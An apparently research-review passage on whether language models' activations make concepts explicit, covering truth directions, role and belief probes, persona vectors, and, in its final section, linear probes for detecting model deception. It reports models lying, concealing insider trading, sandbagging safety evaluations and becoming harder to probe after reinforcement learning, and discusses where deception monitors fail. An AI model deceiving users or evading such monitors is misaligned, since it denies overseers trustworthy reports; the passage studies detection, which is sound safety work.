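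The models disproportionately confused boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the board itself, the models often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R², the share of variation explained, was above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. Another learner recovered Newton's law from every sample when it was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

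These results do not contradict the Othello probes, because a linear probe can recover a concept that the network uses for its original task even if fine-tuning on a new task builds on other features. Vafa and colleagues did not probe the orbit model's activations, so the masses and forces could be present there, or even explicit. The Othello probes are also scored differently, by individual square. At 99.6% accuracy per square, a probe would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time if errors were independent.

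Architecture may matter too. A transformer can use the full list of moves at every step, so it doesn't have to store everything needed for the rest of the game in a single vector, whereas a recurrent network must carry that information forward in its state. In a simpler task, where an agent moves between five positions on a line, the transformer did worse than all the recurrent and state-space models at giving the same answer for the same position (0.48 against 0.57–0.78). This result fits the explanation, though Vafa and colleagues did not test it directly.

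### How a direction for truth can arise

Ordinary sentences also have hidden variables, such as whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that language models separate true from false statements along a linear direction, and that a probe trained on one dataset of statements works on others. Garg compared their probes with classifiers that use only the letters and words of a statement. Such a classifier was 97–99% accurate on comparisons of numbers, so a probe trained and tested on those statements is little evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained the classifier on numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97%. The truth probes therefore generalize to new topics, at least for these simple statements.

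*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model trained only to predict words learns to encode whether statements are true because true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether its author got the facts wrong.

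Their toy model makes the idea precise. Each training text has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict y′ better if it first checks whether y was correct. With very many possible attributes, this check lowers the average loss on y′ by

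−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is 0.69 when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.06 when ρ is 0.99.

The model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. In the simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, training leads the layer to do the following:

1. "France" adds a component for its memorised capital, Paris, and subtracts one for France.
2. "Paris" adds a component for the country it belongs to, France, and subtracts one for Paris. The contributions of a true pair therefore largely cancel.
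3. "Rome" in place of "Paris" would add Italy and subtract Rome. The sum would then be −France + Italy + Paris − Rome, in which nothing cancels.
4. A normalisation step divides the whole vector by its length. After a true pair the vector is short, so this step amplifies the remaining components, including the prediction for x′. The model becomes more confident in the memorised answer.

Before step 4, true pairs lie near the centre with false pairs scattered around them, so no single threshold on a weighted sum can separate them. Suppose every vector also has a constant entry of 1. If a true pair adds nothing else, that entry is still 1 after normalisation. If a false pair adds four components of size 1, the vector's length is √5 and normalisation shrinks the entry to about 0.45. A threshold between these two values separates true from false, so normalisation has turned a difference in length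 into a linear feature.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and, at that stage, predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. A linear code for truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, at roughly the same time as the model became less confident after false pairs. The delay is plausible because memorising one of 512 attributes can reduce the loss by up to log 512 ≈ 6.2 nats, while checking for truth can reduce it by only about 0.06. When all the weights were trained on only true texts, no such code emerged.

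Small transformers trained on sentences about real people and places went through the same two phases. However, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each model on one kind of fact and paired true sentences only with other true sentences. They did not test whether the direction generalized to other kinds of fact.

Evidence from full-size models supports the mechanism's consequences more strongly than the mechanism itself. In Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier separated true from false sentences about which language a person speaks with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the direction from false to true at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more likely again, so the model uses this direction. But the model might also have produced false answers by continuing the pattern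 in its prompt, which would not require true statements to appear near other true statements in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues consider their mechanism one possibility and do not expect large models to implement it exactly.

In this account, "true" means consistent with the claims common in the training data. A widely repeated error would count as true. Someone who sincerely repeats a rare error would count as saying something false, even though they aren't lying.

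### Which concepts come out explicit

According to the theory, next-token prediction tends to make explicit the concepts that affect word choice in many contexts, such as gender, language and sentiment. The studies collected by Lee and colleagues are mostly consistent with this, but they also include other forms.

| Form found | Concept | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
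| Single direction | Gender, plural, language of a word | Llama 2 7B |
| Linear map from one word's vector to another's | Frequent pairs, such as country and capital | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |
| Circle | Days of the week, months of the year | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Concentric shells | Position in a sequence | GRU, a recurrent network |
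| No linear form found | Part and whole | Llama 2 7B |
| No linear form found | Rare pairs, such as company and chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

The day of the week is still explicit when the days lie on a circle, even though they don't lie in order along a single line. The seven points are the corners of a heptagon, so a linear classifier with a separate weighted sum for each day can pick out every one. Concentric shells are harder to read, for the same reason that the truth code is harder to read before normalisation.

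The contrast between frequent and rare pairs suggests that a model can learn a fact without representing its relation linearly. Models had learned many company–executive pairs well, but no linear map led from one to the other. Frequency in the training data predicts which relations become linear, though Lee and colleagues note that nobody has shown that it is the cause.

A map of the world seems to be partly explicit in language models. Linear probes can read latitude and longitude from Llama-2's activations for place names, but Garg found that short letter sequences in the names alone predict location worldwide with an R² of 0.61. The published probes close 63–77% of the gap between the letter-based score and a perfect score, both worldwide and for places in the United States. Within New York City, letter sequences predict location with an R² of 0.33 and the probes with 0.22 to 0.36, so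 these results are no evidence of a street-level map.

Published probes read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 92–98%, which left the probes almost no room to do better. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so a test of whether the model infers them would need users who give only faint clues.

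## Do models encode who caused what, and what an agent intends?

When a model reads a story in which a nurse pushes a doctor off a ladder, it could encode who pushed whom, whether the push caused the doctor's injury, whether the nurse meant to do it, and what kind of person would write such a story. It could encode one of these and not the others, though researchers often treat encoding them as a single ability.

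Next-token prediction rewards all four to some extent. After "The nurse insulted the doctor and then apologised to the", a model that encodes both people but not their roles has to split its prediction between "doctor" and "nurse". Motives help predict longer stretches of text, since a nurse who pushed someone by accident is more likely to call for help in the next sentence than one who did it on purpose. The writer's character affects word choice throughout a text.

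Captions rarely mention motives, and a single frame often doesn't show them, so captioning and contrastive training do little to reward a model for encoding them.

### Who acts on whom

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama-2-7B and Persimmon-8B. They compared sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that keeps the same agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted upon), and with an active version that swaps them. In all four models, the original sentence's vector was closer to that of the swapped version, but people rated the passive version as more similar to the original.

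A measure of overall similarity could miss a small component that encodes roles, so Denning and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same agent and patient. They used 12 grammatical constructions and tested each classifier on two it had not seen. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer was in GPT-2, and its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the constructions.

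This test may underestimate how well the models encode roles, because the classifier received the difference between two sentence vectors. Suppose one direction has the value 1 when the man gives the milk to the woman and −1 when she gives it to him. Along this direction, the difference is 0 when the roles match and 2 or −2 when they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so a linear classifier can perform poorly even if a probe on single sentences would identify the roles perfectly.

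Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, probed single sentences. They used three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and varied each noun's role and position and the sentence construction. The probe had to classify a given noun as the agent or the patient.

| Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of sentence, familiar nouns | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
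| Probe at the noun, new nouns | 59.4% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| Same, on a small random projection | 71.3% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| Model's own answer | 79.0% | 88.3% | 99.0% |

The activations clearly contain role information, but accuracy on new nouns was only slightly above chance, and a random projection of the activations did about as well. At the end of the sentence, the probes fell to 28% on new nouns. A likely obstacle there is that a probe trained on doctors and teachers has no basis for choosing between the driver's role and the passenger's. Each probe also had only two noun pairs to learn a general direction from. The results therefore support a role code that depends on the nouns and leave open whether a general one exists.

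Roles may be easier to detect in attention weights. Denning and colleagues used the weights of a single attention head in BERT to tell, with 79% accuracy, whether two sentences had the same roles. For comparison, about 70% of people rated pairs with matching roles as more similar.

Evidence on whether models use this role information is mixed. Dawlah and colleagues started with a set of directions that each correspond to a word the model might produce, and removed the ten most active ones at the noun. This lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. Pushing activations along a fitted role direction affected binding no more than pushing them along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence. However, a separate check of the editing method failed in all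 three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

The part of the activations made up of these word directions also contained little information about roles. Even for familiar nouns, probes on it reached 57–59%, slightly less than probes on a random projection of the same size. A monitor that lists active concepts could therefore produce much the same list whether a model plans to deceive a user or a user plans to deceive the model.

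### Cause or mere sequence

A model can predict "broke" after "the glass fell" whether it encodes a causal link or just a common sequence. The difference matters more when a text describes an intervention. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that scientific writing contains many such descriptions, such as that holding one variable fixed removes the correlation between two others. Some causal knowledge should help a model predict these texts. But the same work notes that when GPT-4 identifies the direction of causation correctly, it draws on cues such as the order of events, and a probe could rely on the same cues.

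Most research measures models' answers instead of their activations. For example, the tasks in the survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) include deciding whether one event caused another and choosing the most plausible cause from a list. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) is an exception. It gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a record of interventions on a system, then asked a yes-or-no question about an intervention's direct target or its delay. A linear probe on the last layer scored 0.958 on the source data. This shows that, in one artificial setting, the answer was readable from the activations when the model had just received the question.

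*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studies the effects of simple actions, such as putting an object in a box or removing it. Probes could detect whether an object had been removed. Erasing the direction for "put" in a few early layers made the model leave out the added object and keep the others, as expected. Editing the "remove" signal at the token naming the box did not work. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes decoding later story events from steering the model towards them, but a later event is not necessarily caused by an earlier one.

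This evidence is too limited to show whether models represent cause explicitly. A convincing probe would have to distinguish cases like "the alarm rang and woke the guard" from cases like "the alarm rang after the guard woke" on topics it wasn't trained on, without relying on the order of mention or words such as "because".

### What a character believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They then added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, one to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

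Many heads encoded the truth. Most were at chance for Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% on validation stories. Noor believes the statement exactly when it is true if she saw the swap, and exactly when it is false if she didn't. Her belief is therefore the exclusive-or of whether she missed the swap and whether the statement is true. A linear probe can't compute this from the two facts separately, so the best heads apparently combine them. Picking the best of many heads on the validation set inflates the top scores somewhat.

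Zhu and colleagues then steered the selected heads towards "the character believes it, but it is false". The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
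| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral got many more scenarios entirely right. DeepSeek mostly made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, which could happen if the direction only made it favour the outdated answer. A direction found with belief questions also partly transferred to questions about what the character would do next, raising Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 40%. These results suggest that beliefs are explicit in some heads and that Mistral uses them, at least in stories of this type.

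Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps of the computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second. At each drink's token, it stores the marks of the matching character and object. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, the model first uses attention to match their marks and retrieve the drink's mark, "second". A later attention step uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

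To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story, where Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the last token's vector from that run into the run on the original story. Copying it at layer 56 or later changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither question. In those layers, the vector evidently encodes "the first drink" rather than the drink's name. A probe for the name could therefore find nothing there, even though the model later uses the drink's position to look up the name.

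Prakash and colleagues suggest why next-token prediction might favour this arrangement. The model processes the story before the question appears. Storing marks that let it look things up later takes less computation than working out in advance what every character believes about every object.

The lookup is not specific to beliefs, because it would work equally well for a question such as "What did Carla put in the cup?" For sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model has a further step that makes information about what Carla did available for questions about Bob. But even the mechanism for false beliefs seems to be general. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world.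 The same pattern appeared for outdated photographs and for tasks without natural language. A probe on such heads may therefore detect that a representation is outdated rather than that someone is mistaken.

Belief representations become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but small changes to the format of a test can still make models fail it.

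### Why a character acts

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the sentence that states why the person acted: from duty, to help others, for personal gain or to harm someone. They trained linear probes on Gemma 4 12B at the position where the model was about to rate the person's motive. In the layers they used, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.8 on new events.

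Every event appears with all four motives, so the probe can't infer the motive from the action, but it could still rely on the wording of the motive sentence. To check for this with intent to harm, Wu and Shi added texts that deny the motive, which the probe had to avoid classifying as intent to harm. This rules out a simple detector of hostile words, though the probe's training data also included denials. They did not run this check for the other three motives.

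Wu and Shi applied the probes to a story in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and either reports him or keeps quiet. On the scale they used, 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the clinic, the probe score for intent to harm was 0.10 and the model's own rating was −0.02. The probe score and rating were 0.69 and 1.18 for duty, and 0.05 and 0.79 for concern for others. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice in this story, and that its ratings indicate more virtue than its internal representations do.

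The second conclusion depends on how well the probes detect implied motives. Adding a sentence about a grudge raised the harm probe's reading by 0.24 and the model's rating by 0.20. But adding a sentence about a rivalry for a position raised the self-interest probe's reading by only 0.03 and the model's rating by 0.50. Either the model adds self-interest when it answers, or it encodes implied self-interest in a form that a probe trained on stated motives misses. The same could be true of concern for others.

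The model also seldom mentions malice unless the story suggests it. In a similar story, people named a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in 8.5–16.3% of their explanations, depending on the version, while the model did so in at most 1%. When the story included a sentence giving the character a grudge, the model named such a wish in 55–93% of its explanations.

Steering shows that the model uses something in these activations, but it may not be the individual motive. Wu and Shi added the average difference in activations between texts about harming someone and texts about duty. This raised the rating of intent to harm to the human level, but it raised the rating of self-interest almost as far and also increased the rating of concern for others. Steering along the probe's weights had almost no effect until it was so strong that the model stopped answering with a number. As with the birth-year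 probes of Emneby and colleagues, the direction that best predicts a concept may work poorly for steering.

Stated motives are thus explicit in one model that has just received a question about them. The evidence for implied motives is mixed.

### Accident or intent

All the motives Wu and Shi studied are reasons for a deliberate act. To find out whether a model distinguishes deliberate harm from an accident, researchers need stories in which the act and its result stay the same while the intent changes.

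For example, Ben knows that Carl is allergic to peanuts. He makes Carl a sandwich from the left jar, which contains peanut butter, and Carl falls ill. In one version, Ben thinks the left jar contains peanut butter and the right jar almond butter. In the other, he thinks the left jar contains almond butter and the right jar peanut butter. The two versions use the same words in a different order and describe the same act and harm, but Ben serves the peanuts on purpose only in the first.

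A probe could still pass by detecting that Ben's belief is wrong. The heads that Sahin and colleagues describe might make this easy. Adding two stories in which the left jar really contains almond butter rules out this shortcut.

| Ben thinks he is serving | He is serving | Carl falls ill | Ben's belief is wrong | Ben means to serve peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter | Peanut butter | Yes | No | Yes |
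| Almond butter | Peanut butter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peanut butter | Almond butter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Almond butter | Almond butter | No | No | No |

The last three columns all differ, so a probe for harm or for mistaken beliefs would be right only half the time about what Ben meant to do. Ben should take the right jar in half the stories, or the word order would reveal the answer. Researchers would then test the probe on other topics, such as a driver who mistakes one pedal for the other. To test whether the model uses Ben's intent, they could copy the activations for Ben's belief from one version of the story into another. If his intent affects the model's predictions, a story that the model had continued with Ben shocked at Carl's reaction should now continue with Ben unsurprised.

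### People in pictures and video

A photograph of Carl falling ill could illustrate either of the first two stories, but pictures give better evidence of who acts on whom. *ROLECUE* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can match a scene to sentences such as "Blue is pushed by red" in several languages. Large recent models mostly can, but some smaller ones fail to identify the agent in the picture, and others misread sentences that mention the patient (the one acted on) before the agent.

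Video is harder for models. In *ActionLens* (2026), models scored near 70% on changes over time but as low as 34% on telling actors apart. Most were near chance at judging gaze, while people scored 89.6%. These tests record only the models' answers, but *InterRole* (2026) also probes the activations of models that receive two people's movements as separate inputs. In existing models, the probes for each person's role followed the input slot instead of the person, and their accuracy fell below chance when the researchers swapped the two inputs.

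Vision networks also differ from people in judging whether two people are facing each other or interacting, according to Garcia and colleagues (2025), cited in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025). That work attributes the difference to missing information about bodies, such as gaze direction and physical contact. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) suggests that the information may instead be present but not explicit. Its video models did not match people's judgments of how similar social scenes are, but a little fine-tuning on those judgments improved the match. However, the fine-tuning may also have taught the models something new.

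Posture is at most indirect evidence of intent, since a hand on someone's shoulder may be pushing or steadying them. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that linear probes can decode characters' beliefs from many attention heads in LLaVA-Next-Video. Because this model combines a vision encoder with a language model, the result does not show that the vision encoder represents beliefs. None of these studies separates intent from the postures and movements that usually accompany it.

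### What kind of person is writing

To find a direction for a writer's trait, such as sarcasm or hostility, researchers can collect activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers use these persona vectors to monitor a trait, and strengthen or suppress it by adding or subtracting v. The steering shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but not whether the direction represents a character or just a tone.

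Studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly, raise the same issue. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links the change to individual features that resemble personas. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sorted by hand the 200 features that such fine-tuning strengthened most and the 200 that it weakened most, and found that most had no apparent connection to alignment. Among the rest, fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, which is a way of writing, and manipulation, which is closer to an aim, as well as features for role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions. It weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity.

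*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created them. It also compares interventions on these directions with random interventions, and tries to separate persona from style, which earlier work on activations had found entangled.

A writer's hidden intention may be harder to detect than a trait. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), detection scores range from chance to nearly perfect, depending on the intention, the model that wrote the text and the model that judged it.

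To test directly whether a probe detects character or tone, researchers could train it on rude swindlers and polite, honest advisers, then apply it to polite swindlers and rude, honest advisers. A probe that had learned tone would get nearly all of the new cases wrong.

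## Is deception explicit in a language model's activations?

A model that recognises a swindler in a story does not necessarily represent that it is misleading a user. If a model explicitly represented its own deception, a linear probe could flag lies that cannot be detected from the text alone, with very little extra computation. Whether deception is explicit depends partly on what the word means, because it covers several properties that different probes detect.

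### The parts of a deception

In the usual sense, a liar says something false, knows it is false, and says it to mislead. A statement can meet some of these conditions without meeting all three.

| Case | Statement is false | Speaker believes it is false | Speaker aims to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Line in a story or play | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
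| Lie that happens to be true | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes |

Most researchers leave out the last column. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies "knowing falsehoods" and sets aside intent and misleading truths. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model gives the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

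Even leaving aside the aim to deceive, a lie is harder for a linear probe to detect than either the model's belief or its statement. A lie is a mismatch between the two, which is the exclusive-or problem again, so lying is explicit only if the model itself compares them and stores the result.

### What each probe learns to tell apart

A probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data.

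| Positive examples | Negative examples | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | True statements | Falsity |
| A fact after an instruction to deceive | The same fact after an instruction to be honest | The instruction |
| Answers in deceptive roles | Answers in honest roles | The role and its manner of speaking |
| A denial of knowing something the model knows | The same denial about something nobody can know | Whether the model knows the answer |
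| A claim that contradicts the conversation | A claim that agrees with it | Knowing falsehood |

None of these contrasts isolates the intent to mislead, though the second row, instruction pairs, comes closest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe is then used to identify which prompt preceded the statement.

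The model did not write these replies, so it has not deceived anyone, although Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes capture the intent to deceive. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, applied the same procedure to replies that made no claims that could be false, and a probe could still distinguish the two instructions.

The instruction is also an imperfect label when the model writes its own answers, because models do not always obey. If a model lies in a share d_h of cases under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally frequent, the instruction and the lie agree in a share

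½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of cases. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 12% of cases under the honest instruction and 69% under the deceptive one, so the two labels agreed only 78.5% of the time.

### AUROC and the first results

Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting half:

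AUROC = P(s_lie > s_honest) + ½ P(s_lie = s_honest).

If a probe scores two lies 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.1, the lie has the higher score in three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to rank honest answers above lies. AUROC measures only the ranking, but a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging answers. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss every lie if the threshold is too high.

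In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on pairs of instructions about simple facts and tested them on cases such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Jayabahu gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, which is striking given such simple training data. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that the probes responded partly to whether a scenario had anything to do with deception.

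The share of lies such a probe catches is less certain. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of honest answers, but *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set it using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught in a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC.

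### One general probe or many specific ones

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and bluffing, and tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers.

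| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row is an upper bound, because the researchers used each dataset's own labels to choose its probe, and the best of 16 scores is partly luck. But the probe that scored best on half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the result is not only luck. Knowing the type of deception in advance also helped, but not reliably. On new data written for each type, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and was among the three best in 8.

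Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear readout can therefore separate lies from honest answers in each setting, but the readout differs from one setting to the next. A similar pattern appeared in Ding's camera experiments with scanned household objects, where each pair of objects had its own code for direction.

Natarajan and colleagues explain the small effect of the facts by saying that the probes detect intent. But a probe that had found one general direction for intent should not depend so heavily on the wording of the instructions. The standard probe's false alarms also suggest that it detects something other than intent. It often flagged fiction, and it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose role called for protecting the company. In the Boeing case, it may have responded to the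 model's departure from its role.

### Results on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains seven datasets with a total of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models generated. In one of them, "harm pressure, knowledge", a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. In "gender secret", a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The table shows AUROCs that Al Zami and colleagues report for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on six of the datasets. The persona direction is the average activation in 12 deceptive roles minus the average in 13 honest ones.

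| Dataset | Instruction pairs, layer 20 | Instruction pairs, layer 40 | Persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Harm pressure, choice | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gender secret | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

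The two instruction-pair probes are built the same way at different layers, but their results on insider trading and on the knowledge questions are nearly reversed. On the knowledge questions, the layer-40 probe has an AUROC of 0.94 but flags none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

Even the high AUROCs in that row are weak evidence that the activations represent lying. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, while most honest answers claim it. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations, and some random directions in the activations reach 0.926.

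Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The persona direction scored 0.72, no better than the best random directions (0.73), and the knowledge direction scored 0.79.

The knowledge direction is the difference in average activations between 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The same denials were inserted after both sets, so the difference cannot come from the reply. The direction beat random directions on identical replies in Llama and Mistral (0.84 against 0.76) and narrowly in Qwen (0.60 against 0.58). It did not beat them in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

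This direction seems to isolate whether the model knows the answer, which makes a denial false but is not itself a lie. Even this interpretation is uncertain, because the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions. An instruction-pair probe did about as well on the same replies (0.78).

### Did reinforcement learning remove the truth?

Models that learn to deceive because it earns reward may be harder to monitor than models that deceive because they were instructed to. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with no reward for evading a probe. Jayabahu reports that after reinforcement learning, probes trained on data from other domains had an average AUROC of 0.376 across four models, with a large standard deviation of 0.261. On-domain probes remained effective.

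Jayabahu shows that a probe's training data can produce an AUROC below 0.5. The same score could also suggest that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for | In the probe's training data |
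|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

With an ally, the bit and the required answer are always equal, so the training data cannot determine which of them the probe detects. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that follows the answer will rank the rival cases backwards, and its AUROC for the bit will be exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the answer.

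Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in rival cases, while a probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. In several models where the ally-trained probe failed at the last layer, it identified the bit perfectly at earlier layers, so the later layers may shift towards representing the answer.

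Refitting a probe for every condition can also give misleading results. Across 14 versions of the instructions to the same Llama model, refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Comparisons of a model before and after training should therefore include a fixed probe as well as refitted ones.

The reply to Taufeeque and colleagues has limits, most of which Jayabahu acknowledges. The probe trained on both kinds of case had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a monitor may not have. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may have found a stored copy of it. In a harder version, where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe reached 1.000 in the later layers of a Gemma model instructed to deceive, but no model deceived reliably. A probe trained on stated bits fell to 0.282 on inferred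 bits in one model, so the encoding does not carry over between versions.

The experiment also does not show that the model uses the recovered direction. Adding it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The game shows that a low score does not imply that the truth is missing from the activations, but Jayabahu does not claim that the same confusion produced the 0.376 on coding tasks, and the cause of that result remains open. The game concerns only the truth of the bit, and to detect the lie, a probe would have to compare the bit with the answer.

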